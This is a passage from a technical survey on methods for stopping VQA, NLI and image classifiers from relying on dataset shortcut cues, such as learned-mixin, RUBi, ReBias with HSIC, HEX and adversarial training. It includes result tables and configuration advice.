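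On the data with two added tokens, *g* averaged 1.91 when the first token was informative and 0.00 when it was random. Accuracy with random first tokens was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts and 63.2% for ordinary training. In VQA, *g* was 5.61 for a "How many" question whose answer was "2", a common answer, and 0.17 for one whose answer was "17".

The weakness of learned-mixin is that the main model can learn the cue itself and set *g* to zero. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

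*R* = *λ* · *H*(softmax(*g*(*x*) · log *b*)).

*H* is entropy, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For the biased model in the example, the entropy is 1.10 if *g* is 0, 0.39 if *g* is 1, and 0.04 if *g* is 2. The penalty therefore shrinks as *g* grows, which encourages the model to keep using the biased model's predictions during training.

The penalty made a large difference on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with added sentences that resemble the question. Without it, *g* averaged 0.13 and learned-mixin did no better than ordinary training. With it, *g* averaged 5.16 and the score rose from 42.5 to 51.8. The score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

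Clark and colleagues chose *λ* on the shifted test sets because they had no suitable validation data. The results with the penalty are therefore probably too optimistic.

### RUBi

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, developed a method specifically for VQA. It trains the question-only model together with the main model instead of beforehand:

1. A shared encoder turns the question into numbers for both models.
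2. The main model computes a score for each answer from the image and the question.
3. The question-only branch computes a number between 0 and 1 for each answer. These numbers form a mask.
4. The main model's scores are multiplied by the mask, and the main loss is computed from the result. This loss trains the main model, the encoder and the part of the branch that produces the mask.
5. A second loss trains the question-only branch to predict the answer by itself. Cadene and colleagues stop this loss from changing the shared encoder, because it would teach the encoder the cue.
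6. After training, they remove the question-only branch and use the main model's unmasked scores.

The paper's example question asks for the colour of a banana. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask favours the wrong answer, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

Leaving out the second loss lowered UpDown's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 44.2% to 39.5%, about what ordinary training achieves, but lowered the accuracy of two other models by a point or less.

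### Results on VQA-CP

For VQA, Clark and colleagues used a biased model that receives only the question type, which is one of 65 question openings. UpDown treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no decision, so they combined the two models' probabilities for each answer. The table shows percent accuracy on VQA-CP v2.

| Method | Main model | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
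| Reweighting | UpDown | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Product of experts | UpDown | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| Learned-mixin | UpDown | 39.2 | 48.7 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | UpDown | 39.2 | 52.1 |
| RUBi | UpDown | 39.7 | 44.2 |
| RUBi | SAN | 25.0 | 37.6 |
| RUBi | Cadene and colleagues' own baseline | 38.5 | 47.1 |

Product of experts hardly helped, while learned-mixin gained 9.5 points even without the penalty. But a method can raise its score on this test by reversing the training priors, so it matters which types of question improve. With RUBi, Cadene and colleagues' baseline improved from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions. On all other questions, where reversing the priors helps least, it stayed at 43.2%.

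Of the other two models, UpDown fell from 46.1% to 39.6% on those questions, while SAN rose from 21.7% to 32.7%. SAN's gain is better evidence of a real improvement, although SAN still scored below an UpDown model given ordinary training.

Cadene and colleagues also measured the correlation between the image regions the models attended to and those people looked at when answering. With RUBi, it rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for their baseline and from 0.191 to 0.210 for SAN, but fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDown. The correlation between different people was 0.623. RUBi therefore did little to make the models attend to the same regions as people.

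Cadene and colleagues retrained their baseline on VQA v2 and found that RUBi lowered its validation accuracy from 63.1% to 61.2%. This may understate the loss in accuracy, as with other methods retrained on VQA v2. Clark and colleagues report no in-distribution accuracy for VQA.

### Results on MultiNLI and HANS

For HANS, Clark and colleagues' biased model was a linear classifier with five features that measure how closely the hypothesis matches the premise. These include the share of hypothesis words found in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of it. The table shows results for BERT, averaged over eight runs. The last two columns also average over the three heuristics.

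| Training | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

The methods rank differently than they do on VQA-CP. Reweighting, the simplest method, did best, and learned-mixin without the penalty gained less than two points. Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs and suspect that the more complex methods made training less stable.

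Product of experts gained 45 points on non-entailment but lost 34 on entailment. It scored 53.7% on the entailed lexical-overlap pairs, which is close to chance. Some of its gain may come from predicting entailment less often rather than from distinguishing the two classes better.

This trade-off varies between implementations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference* (Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2022) reimplemented product of experts with a slightly different biased model. The debiased model scored 69.9% on HANS, two points more than in Clark and colleagues' experiment, but its accuracy was about 98% on entailment examples and 42% on non-entailment examples. The paper's ordinary BERT already scored 65.6% on HANS, so debiasing gained 4.3 points there and lost 0.6 points on MultiNLI.

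### Choose the biased model

Researchers who know the cue can build a biased model from a few features, as Clark and colleagues did for word overlap. The method then targets only that cue, so other cues can remain.

Training the biased model on **a partial input** requires less knowledge of the data, but the model then misses cues that depend on both parts of the input, such as the word overlap that HANS tests. *FAIRFLOW* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) tested a product-of-experts method with a hypothesis-only model on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.3% on HANS, but fell from 84.3% to 83.4% on MultiNLI and from 61.7% to 61.3% on a separate set of difficult MultiNLI examples.

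Cheng and Amiri's own method instead trains the main model to give all labels equal probability when it receives a partial input (only one sentence, shuffled words or a mostly erased representation). In their comparison, it scored 85.1% on MultiNLI, 64.9% on HANS and 65.4% on the difficult examples.

**A weak model** can serve as the biased model when nobody knows the cue. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) start from the observation that models tend to learn simple patterns first. They added a token that usually named the correct label to 30% of MultiNLI's training examples. Early in training, BERT scored almost 100% when the token was right and almost 0% when it was wrong.

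To build a weak model for the real MultiNLI, they trained a copy of BERT on 2,000 examples for three passes. They chose these settings using only the training data, requiring the weak model to label 60 to 70% of unseen training examples correctly and to give more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9.

This overconfidence was deliberate, because a weak model trained on more examples for a single pass gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, too low to single out biased examples. But a model that is over 90% sure and right only about 60% of the time is badly calibrated. Product of experts can then train the main model to avoid the weak model's answers even when they are right, as in the example with "not".

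A weak model also learns some of the task. Utama and colleagues trained ten weak models and divided MultiNLI's development set by whether a simple word-overlap model was right. The weak models scored 79 to 85% where it was right and 56 to 59% where it was wrong. They evidently relied on overlap, but their scores where it was wrong were still well above chance, so they had also learned other cues, part of the real task, or both. When a weak model has learned part of the real task, training gives less weight to examples that could have taught the main model something useful.

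To reduce this loss, Utama and colleagues gradually weaken the biased model, a technique called *annealing*. They raise its probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescale them. By the end, the probabilities in the example above would go from (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) to (0.08, 0.08, 0.83). But in a test on paraphrase data, lowering the final power to 0 brought the shifted-test scores back to those of ordinary training, so the main model can still pick up the cue late in training.

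They also tested *confidence regularisation*, which changes the training target instead of the prediction. A teacher model, trained normally, assigns each label a probability. The method raises these probabilities to the power 1 − *b*, where *b* is the biased model's probability for the correct label, and rescales them to sum to 1. If the teacher gives (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) for a contradiction and *b* is 0.90, the new target is (0.31, 0.31, 0.38). The main model still trains on the example but learns not to be confident about it.

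Each cell in the table gives accuracy on MultiNLI, then HANS. BERT with ordinary training scored 84.5 and 61.5. The results for the known cue come from earlier papers.

| Method | Known cue | Weak model | Weak model with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 83.5 / 69.2 | 81.4 / 68.6 | 82.3 / 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 82.9 / 67.9 | 80.7 / 68.5 | 81.9 / 66.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.5 / 69.1 | 83.9 / 67.7 | 84.3 / 67.1 |

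The weak model worked about as well on HANS as the features designed for HANS, but it lowered accuracy on MultiNLI more. Annealing recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Confidence regularisation looks best in this table because it barely reduces in-distribution accuracy. However, when Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues reimplemented it with their own biased model, HANS accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 66.3%.

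The weak model may also help with cues that HANS does not test. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularisation on four other NLI datasets. With the weak model, accuracy rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. With the known cue, it rose by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two of them and fell by about half a point on the other two.

A newer method, *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), reaches similar HANS scores without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. It masks the words that most influence a prediction and penalises the model if its output changes. A biased model sets the probability of masking those words in each example. BERT scored 84.5% on MultiNLI, the same as with ordinary training, while its HANS score rose from 62.4% to 68.6%. Li and colleagues list product of experts at 80.7% on MultiNLI, but this is Utama and colleagues' result for the weak model without annealing. Product of experts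 falls less far below 84.5% when the biased model uses a known cue.

Clark and colleagues point out a problem with all the loss-based methods, whichever biased model is used. When the biased model already predicts the right label, these methods do little to train the main model to reach it another way. For example, a contradiction that contains "not" could still teach a model to compare the two sentences, but product of experts nearly removes it from training. Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that blocks the cue and still makes the model solve such examples, but they suspect this would require controlling how the model works internally.

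### Subtract the biased prediction at test time

Another approach leaves training unchanged and corrects the finished model's output. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues do this for NLI by subtracting the biased model's probabilities from the main model's:

corrected score = *p* − *c* · *b*.

The method predicts the label with the highest corrected score. It still needs the biased model at test time, but it does not require retraining the main model, so it also works for models hosted by another company.

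In the earlier example, with *c* = 0.2, the contradiction score falls from 0.40 to 0.22, while entailment and neutral each fall from 0.30 to 0.29. Contradiction is no longer the prediction, but the other two are still tied. If the main model had given contradiction a score of 0.90, the corrected score would be 0.72 and contradiction would still be the prediction.

The constant *c* controls how much to subtract. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues choose the value that brings the biased model's scaled output closest to the main model's output on ordinary validation data, which avoids tuning on the shifted test set.

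| Training | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after | HANS before | HANS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 84.8 | 65.6 | 68.1 |
| Product of experts | 84.2 | 83.9 | 69.9 | 72.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.1 | 84.9 | 66.3 | 71.0 |

Subtraction therefore adds to the gains from training. They also tried a version that Niu and colleagues used for VQA in 2021, which combines the two models' outputs and then subtracts the biased model's contribution. It helped less, raising the HANS score of an ordinarily trained BERT to 66.7%.

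The HANS gains may come from predicting entailment less often rather than from better reasoning. The biased model uses only word overlap and two related features, which vary little among the HANS pairs for each heuristic. Subtracting its output should therefore lower the entailment score by a similar amount on most pairs, much like raising the threshold for predicting entailment. Consistent with this, the model trained with product of experts improved from 37.0% to 46.7% accuracy on the constituent heuristic's non-entailment pairs but fell from 99.1% to 97.3% on its entailment pairs.

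The same calculation could correct for a multimodal language model's biases from pretraining. The model can serve as its own biased model if we run it on each question a second time without the image. Suppose it gives "yellow" 0.50 and "green" 0.40 for a photo of a green banana, but 0.80 and 0.05 without the photo. With *c* = 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.10 for "yellow" and 0.38 for "green", so the answer changes to "green".

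Subtracting too much creates new errors. If the banana is yellow and the model gives "yellow" 0.70 and "green" 0.20, the answer stays "yellow" with *c* = 0.5 but changes to "green" with *c* = 1. The method also needs the model's probabilities and a usable answer without the image, which some models don't provide. When the text alone is enough to answer the question, as in the AI2D question about mosquitoes, subtraction penalises a correct answer that comes from the model's knowledge.

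## How to make a representation independent of a biased model

Product of experts and reweighting give little weight to examples that the biased model gets right, even though the main model could learn from them. ReBias, the image method of Bahng and colleagues, keeps the full loss on every example and adds a penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between the main model's representation and the biased model's. HEX, an earlier image method, removes the part of the main model's output that a biased model's output can predict.

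### Choose a class of biased models

ReBias starts from a class of models, *G*, that can use the cue but little else. For texture in photographs, *G* contains all networks of one architecture that sees only small patches. Bahng and colleagues set two conditions for a good class:

- **It captures the cue.** However the cue is distributed in the data, some model in *G* can predict it from the input. They call this the recall condition.
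- **It captures nothing else.** Given the cue, the output of a model in *G* carries no further information about the signal. They call this the precision condition.

For digits on coloured backgrounds, a network that processes each pixel separately nearly meets both. It can detect the colour but not the shape of the digit.

Real classes, especially those for language, do not fully meet these conditions, so ReBias uses independence as a penalty rather than a strict requirement. The main model can then keep useful features that the biased model also has.

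### Measure dependence with HSIC

Ordinary correlation only detects linear relationships. If *u* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and *v* = *u*², their correlation is zero, although *u* completely determines *v*. ReBias instead uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which is high if pairs of examples with similar representations in one model also tend to have similar representations in the other.

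A *kernel* is a function that measures the similarity of two representations. The usual choice, including in recent work such as *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

*k*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−‖*u* − *v*‖² / 2*σ*²).

The kernel equals 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate controlled by the kernel radius *σ*. With this kernel, the true HSIC is zero if and only if the two representations are independent.

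In practice, researchers estimate HSIC from a batch of *n* examples. Let *K* be the *n* × *n* table of kernel values for the main model, and *L* the same table for the biased model. A common estimate is

HSIC = tr(*KHLH*) / (*n* − 1)², with *H* = *I* − **11**ᵀ/*n*.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, **1** is a column of ones, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The formula amounts to three steps:

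1. From each entry of *K*, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
2. Do the same with *L*.
3. Multiply the entries in matching positions, add up the products, and divide by (*n* − 1)².

Suppose that images 1 and 2 have a red background and images 3 and 4 a blue one. Images 1 and 3 show a seven, and images 2 and 4 show a two. To keep the numbers simple, let the kernel be 1 for two images that a model puts in the same group and 0 otherwise. The biased model groups the images by colour, {1,2} and {3,4}. Every row, column and table average is ½, so after steps 1 and 2 each entry is +½ or −½:

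| Entries | Number | Biased model | Main model groups by colour | Main model groups by digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each image with itself | 4 | +½ | +½ | +½ |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 4 | +½ | +½ | −½ |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 4 | −½ | −½ | +½ |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 4 | −½ | −½ | −½ |

If the main model also groups by colour, all 16 products are +¼. They add up to 4, and the estimate is 4/9. If it groups by digit, eight products are +¼ and eight are −¼, so the estimate is 0.

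Statisticians call this estimate biased, here because it is too high on average. There are three ways to divide four images into two pairs. If the main model's grouping were picked at random from these three, it would be unrelated to colour, but the estimate would still average (4/9 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.15.

ReBias uses an unbiased version:

HSIC₁ = [ tr(*K̃L̃*) + (**1**ᵀ*K̃***1**)(**1**ᵀ*L̃***1**) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀ*K̃L̃***1** / (*n* − 2) ] / (*n*(*n* − 3)).

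*K̃* and *L̃* are the original tables with zeros on the diagonal, which leaves out the comparison of each image with itself. In the example, HSIC₁ is 2/3 if the main model groups by colour and −1/3 for each of the other two groupings, so the three values average zero. Negative values are therefore not a concern. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) notes that this version needs at least four examples.

### Train the two models against each other

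The full objective is

min over *f* of { *L*(*f*) + *λ* · max over *g* of [ HSIC₁(*f*, *g*) − *λ*ᵍ · *L*(*g*) ] },

where *f* is the main model, *g* is a biased model from *G*, and *L*(*f*) and *L*(*g*) are their ordinary losses on the task. Training alternates between the two models. For each batch:

1. Compute both models' representations and HSIC₁.
2. Update the main model to lower *L*(*f*) + *λ* · HSIC₁.
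3. Update the biased model to lower *L*(*g*) − *λ*ᵍ · HSIC₁.

The objective and the published algorithm put *λ*ᵍ in different places, but this makes no difference in Bahng and colleagues' experiments, where both weights are 1. After training, only the main model is needed.

Step 3 makes the biased model more similar to the main model, because the main model should be independent of every model in *G*. If the biased model were fixed, the main model could learn textures that the biased model doesn't use. But the biased model processes only small patches, so it can't represent an object's overall shape, and the main model can lower the penalty by relying on shape.

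Bahng and colleagues can fully explain the penalty's effect only in a simple case, where both models are linear and the inputs follow a normal distribution. In that case, independence means that the two models respond to orthogonal directions in the input, after accounting for the input's covariance. For other models, they show that the penalty tends to push apart the main model's representations of inputs that the biased model represents as similar, and to pull together its representations of inputs that the biased model represents as different.

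There is a limit to how far the penalty can fall. If the training data contained only red sevens and blue twos, grouping the images by digit or by colour would give the same groups, and the simplified kernel would give 4/9 either way. More generally, if a cue predicts the label, a main model that predicts the label well cannot be fully independent of a model that captures the cue. The weight *λ* therefore trades accuracy on the training distribution against independence.

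Real kernels also respond to variation within each group, so the penalty is based on more information. In a two-dimensional example where the cue always matched the label in training, ReBias raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 55% to 89%.

### Results on images and video

For the digits, the main model was a four-layer network with 7 × 7 filters, and the biased model was the same network with 1 × 1 filters. Bahng and colleagues varied how often the background colour matched the label in training, then tested on digits with random colours. In *RC2020 Report*, Chakraborty and Das (2021) repeated this experiment with the original code and added weaker cues. All figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

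| Colour matches label in training | Plain, original | ReBias, original | Plain, repeated | ReBias, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 21.1 |
| 99.7% | 33.4 | 64.2 | 48.6 | 62.0 |
| 99.5% | 72.1 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| 99.0% | 89.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| 98.0% | – | – | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| 95.0% | – | – | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| 90.0% | – | – | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| 85.0% | – | – | 98.4 | 98.2 |

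The largest gain, at the 99.7% setting, was 30.8 points in the original experiment but only 13.4 in the repetition. Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1% of the original ones, yet their plain model scored 15 points higher than the original plain model at this setting. The plain model's original score was very uncertain, with a standard error of 12.1 points, compared with 0.8 for ReBias.

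ReBias gave no advantage when 99.0% or fewer of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. The dataset has 60,000 training images, so about 600 have an unusual colour at 99.0%, compared with 180 at 99.7%. Those 600 were evidently enough for the plain model to learn the digits' shapes.

This matters for language, where most known cues, such as negation words in MultiNLI, are much weaker. But digits are also easy to recognise, and a plain model might need many more exceptions to the cue in order to learn a harder task.

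The experiments with photographs and videos used more realistic cues. For photographs, the main model was ResNet18, and the biased model was BagNet18, which processes patches of 43 × 43 pixels. The images had no texture labels, so a program sorted them into nine clusters by texture. The texture-balanced score averages accuracy over every combination of cluster and class that has more than ten images, so unusual combinations count as much as common ones.

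For videos, the biased model processed each frame separately. Both models were trained on ten classes of human actions from the Kinetics dataset. The test set for distribution shift, Mimetics, shows mime artists performing the same actions without the usual objects and scenery.

| Test | Plain | ReBias |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ImageNet classes, ordinary test | 90.8 ± 0.6 | 91.9 ± 1.7 |
| Nine ImageNet classes, texture-balanced | 88.8 ± 0.6 | 90.5 ± 1.7 |
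| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 24.9 ± 1.1 | 29.6 ± 1.6 |
| Kinetics | 54.5 ± 3.2 | 55.8 ± 3.1 |
| Mimetics | 18.9 ± 0.4 | 22.4 ± 1.3 |

The figures after ± are standard errors over three runs. The 1.7-point gain in texture-balanced accuracy is no larger than the standard error for ReBias, so it could be chance. The gains on ImageNet-A and Mimetics are clearer, although 22.4% is still low for a test with ten classes.

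It is also unclear whether ReBias reduced the model's reliance on texture. Bahng and colleagues compared classes in which one texture cluster dominates with the remaining classes. ResNet18 scored 90.6% on the first group and 86.3% on the second, a gap of 4.3 points. With ReBias, the scores were 94.8% and 90.4%, a gap of 4.4 points. Accuracy rose about equally on both groups, so the model may have become a better classifier without relying less on texture.

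Changing the optimiser had a similar effect. In another comparison, replacing Adam with AdamP raised ReBias's texture-balanced score from 92.6% to 94.5%. A fair test therefore needs to train ReBias and the plain model with the same optimiser.

Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet results. Their graphics card had enough memory for batches of only 16 images instead of 128, and ReBias's gradients grew out of control after the first pass through the data. Adding up gradients over eight batches before each update did not help. The original authors confirmed that HSIC needs large batches and that accumulating gradients isn't a substitute for them.

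This is because HSIC compares pairs of examples within a batch. A batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs, while eight batches of 16 contain only 960. But batch size may not explain the whole failure. The BagNet18 model, which was trained without HSIC, scored 0% on the texture-balanced test in the repetition and 65.9% in the original, so something else in the setup probably differed too.

### Project out a superficial model with HEX

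Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, introduced HEX to make image classifiers less reliant on texture. Their superficial model, which plays the role of the biased model, uses a table of how often each pair of brightness values occurs in neighbouring pixels. HEX works as follows:

1. For each batch, compute the main representation *h* and the superficial representation *g*. Normalise each column of both so that they have the same scale.
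2. Run one shared classifier three times. *F*ᴬ is its output for *h* and *g* together, *F*ᴳ its output for *g* with *h* replaced by zeros, and *F*ᴾ its output for *h* with *g* replaced by zeros. Each output is a table with one row per example and one column per label.
3. Remove from *F*ᴬ everything that a linear regression on *F*ᴳ can predict:
   *F*ᴸ = (*I* − *F*ᴳ(*F*ᴳᵀ*F*ᴳ)⁻¹*F*ᴳᵀ) *F*ᴬ.
4. Compute the loss from *F*ᴸ and update all parts of the network. Optionally, add a loss on *F*ᴳ so that the superficial model learns cues that are relevant to the task.
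5. After training, predict with *F*ᴾ, which doesn't need the superficial model.

Suppose a single column of superficial scores for the four coloured digits is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates red from blue, and the matching column of combined scores is (3, 1, −1, −3). Regressing the combined scores on the superficial scores gives a coefficient of (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2. Subtracting twice the superficial scores from the combined scores leaves (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates the sevens from the twos.

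Unlike HSIC, this projection removes only linear relationships. It also needs more examples in a batch than there are labels, because otherwise the inverse in step 3 does not exist.

Wang and colleagues checked how much of the signal their superficial model captures. They trained it to recognise digits in images from four datasets, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the source dataset and the digit from its features. The classifier identified the dataset 73.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, but the digit only 16.1% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. With features from an ordinary one-layer network, the figures were 68.6% and 44.7%. The same check would show how far a biased model for language is from meeting the precision condition.

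The PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With training on three of these styles and testing on the fourth, HEX raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 70.2%. In another experiment, HEX was better than the plain model in only one of three tests.

HEX fails when its superficial model misses the cue. In the coloured-digit experiment of Bahng and colleagues, it averaged 18.0% over the four cue strengths, compared with 51.2% for the plain model, because it was designed to remove texture and the cue was colour. HEX can also stop having any effect if all its parts train together, because *F*ᴳ may learn something irrelevant and the projection then removes nothing useful.

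### Configure ReBias for VQA and NLI

The settings below are starting points based on the image experiments of Bahng and colleagues and on existing biased models for language.

| Setting | VQA | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Main representation | Vector that combines question and image, just before the answer classifier | Vector for the sentence pair, just before the label classifier |
| Biased model | Question-only network | Bag-of-words or hypothesis-only network |
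| Biased representation | Its last hidden layer | Its last hidden layer |
| Kernel | RBF, with the median distance as radius | RBF, with the median distance as radius |
| Batch size | 512 or more | 256 or more |
| Weights *λ* and *λ*ᵍ | Start at 1 | Start at 1 |

In VQA, the penalty is better applied to the combined image and question vector, which can depend on the image as well as the question. It should not apply to the question encoder's output, because the model needs the question to know what to look for. For images, Bahng and colleagues likewise used the last features before the classifier. If training is unstable, the penalty can be applied to the answer or label scores, as they did in their video experiment, but then it no longer acts directly on the representation.

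In NLI, the choice of representation depends on the main model. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (Zhou and Bansal, 2020) adapts HEX to a model that turns each sentence into a vector and then combines the two vectors. It avoids models such as BERT, which compare the sentences word by word through attention, because most of the inference in these models happens before any single vector summarises the pair. ReBias can be applied to the vector that BERT passes to its classifier, but the same concern applies.

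**The biased model.** *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) uses a two-layer network on top of the question encoding, and *LPF* (2021) uses a similar branch with an ordinary classification loss. Both take the encoding from the main model. For ReBias, a separate question encoder is safer, because step 3 would otherwise train the main model's encoder to predict answers from the question alone.

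For NLI, the bag-of-words network of Zhou and Bansal is a suitable biased model. It passes word vectors through an attention layer that receives no information about word order, then averages them to get one vector per sentence, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The next layer takes [*h*₁; *h*₂; *h*₁ − *h*₂; *h*₁ ⊙ *h*₂] as input, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The difference and the product help the network detect words that the two sentences share. A hypothesis-only network can instead learn cues from the hypothesis's word order. To cover both kinds of cue, one could train both networks and add a separate HSIC penalty for each.

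The choice of kernel radius matters because HSIC₁ is zero whenever all pairs of different examples have the same kernel value. This happens if the radius is so small that every value is near 0, or so large that every value is near 1. With a fixed radius, the main model could lower the penalty by making its activations larger, without changing what they encode. For ImageNet, the original code therefore sets the radius to the median distance between representations, which it estimates from a random quarter of the training data, according to Chakraborty and Das. Recomputing the radius after every pass through the data keeps it in a useful range.

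Bahng and colleagues used batches of 256 examples for digits and 128 for photographs and videos. VQA probably needs larger batches because it has many kinds of question. With 65 question openings, a batch of 256 contains only about four examples of each on average, and many pairs of examples are unrelated. The three NLI labels are easier to cover, but language models often train on batches of about 32, which contain 496 pairs, compared with 32,640 in a batch of 256.

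If memory is too small, there is a workaround that gives the same gradient as a large batch:

1. Compute the representations for the whole batch without storing the intermediate activations.
2. Compute HSIC₁ and its gradient for each representation.
3. Run the model again on small groups of examples and pass each group's share of the gradient back through it. Any random dropout must be the same in both runs.

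Another option is to freeze a pretrained model and debias only its output. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It trains small mappings that make the features less dependent on an unwanted attribute, using a dependence measure related to HSIC, while keeping the features dependent on the label and the image and text features aligned. Because CLIP stays fixed, the method can compare many examples at once. The kernel matrices grow with the square of the number of examples, so the method approximates them with random features. It requires a label for the unwanted attribute on each example, or CLIP's own prediction of that label, instead of a biased model.

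### Configure HEX for VQA and NLI

In their NLI tests, Zhou and Bansal start from a trained model, keep its bottom layer fixed, and normalise the columns in each batch. They weight the loss on *F*ᴸ by 1.0 and the loss on *F*ᴳ by 0.3. NLI has only three labels, so any ordinary batch is large enough for the projection.

VQA is harder because models often choose among about 3,000 answers, so the standard formula would need a batch of more than 3,000 questions. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of *F*ᴳᵀ*F*ᴳ makes it invertible with a smaller batch, but the projection could then remove nearly everything from *F*ᴬ.

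An untested solution is to make the question-only representation narrow. If it has 64 numbers and the shared classifier is linear, *F*ᴳ has at most 65 independent columns, however many answers there are. With a batch of 512, most of *F*ᴬ would then remain intact. A pseudo-inverse has to replace the inverse, since it also works when columns depend on each other.

### Monitor training

**The biased model's accuracy** should stay close to that of the same model trained alone. In ReBias, the reward for matching the main model can pull the biased model away from the cue, and in HEX, *F*ᴳ can become irrelevant. In both cases, the main model might become independent of something other than the cue.

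An HSIC value means little by itself because it depends on the kernel and the batch. Two useful references are the value after randomly shuffling the biased model's representations among the examples, which breaks any real dependence, and the value for a main model trained without the penalty.

*Bipartite Graph Variational Auto-Encoder with Fair Latent Representation* (2024) uses an HSIC penalty during training and then tests for independence. If the two variables are independent, *n* times the first, biased estimate approximately follows a gamma distribution, which gives a p-value. In NLI and VQA, a good main model would usually fail this test, because the training data links the cue to the label. Calculating HSIC separately for each label makes more sense. For NLI, a batch of 256 has about 85 examples per label. For VQA, this is practical only for common answers such as "yes" and "no".

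HSIC can fall because the representations have become independent, or because almost all kernel values have become equal. A histogram of the kernel values shows which happened.

**Accuracy and stability.** In-distribution accuracy shows whether the penalty is too strong, and a shifted validation set shows whether it helps. On the coloured digits, accuracy on random colours rose as HSIC fell. Wang and colleagues found that HEX's performance sometimes fluctuated sharply during training, so they kept the version with the best validation accuracy. When Chakraborty and Das had exploding gradients with ReBias, changing the optimiser, learning rate and kernel radius did not solve the problem. Their experience suggests checking the batch size first.

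## How to erase a cue from a representation and check that it is gone

In ReBias and HEX, a biased model defines the cue. Adversarial training and projection instead start from a specific prediction that the representation should no longer support, such as predicting the answer from the question alone or whether a hypothesis contains a negation. Adversarial training changes the encoder until a classifier fails at this prediction, while projection removes directions from an already trained representation. The information often remains after either method, so researchers have to train a new classifier afterwards to check whether it is gone.

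### Train the encoder against an adversary

An *adversary* is a second classifier that learns to make the unwanted prediction from part of the main model's representation. For VQA, it works as follows:

1. The question encoder turns the question into a vector *q*. The main model combines *q* with the image and computes its usual loss, *L*.
2. The adversary predicts the answer from *q* alone, with loss *L*ᵃ.
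3. Training updates the adversary to lower *L*ᵃ, and the rest of the main model to lower *L*.
4. It updates the question encoder to lower *L* − *λL*ᵃ, so the encoder improves when the adversary gets worse.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary implements step 4. It passes *q* to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −*λ*. If raising an entry of *q* would help the adversary, the layer pushes that entry down.

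The adversary predicts the answer, not the cue, so it penalises anything in the question that narrows down the answer, including useful information. In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, a large *λ* removed even the information that "What color" questions need a colour as the answer from the encoding. The paper therefore adds an entropy term, which trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions uncertain and the main model's predictions confident once the image is added. The table shows accuracy in percent.

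| Main model | Training | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Other | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | Ordinary | 25.0 | 38.4 | 21.7 | 52.4 |
| SAN | Adversary | 27.2 | 54.5 | 16.3 | 52.2 |
| SAN | Adversary and entropy term | 33.3 | 56.7 | 26.0 | 52.3 |
| UpDown | Ordinary | 39.7 | 42.3 | 46.1 | 63.5 |
| UpDown | Adversary | 40.1 | 42.3 | 46.3 | 60.5 |
| UpDown | Adversary and entropy term | 41.2 | 65.5 | 35.5 | 62.8 |

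With both terms, SAN improved on all question types. UpDown gained 23 points on yes/no questions but lost more than 10 on "other" questions, which suggests that it partly reversed the training priors.

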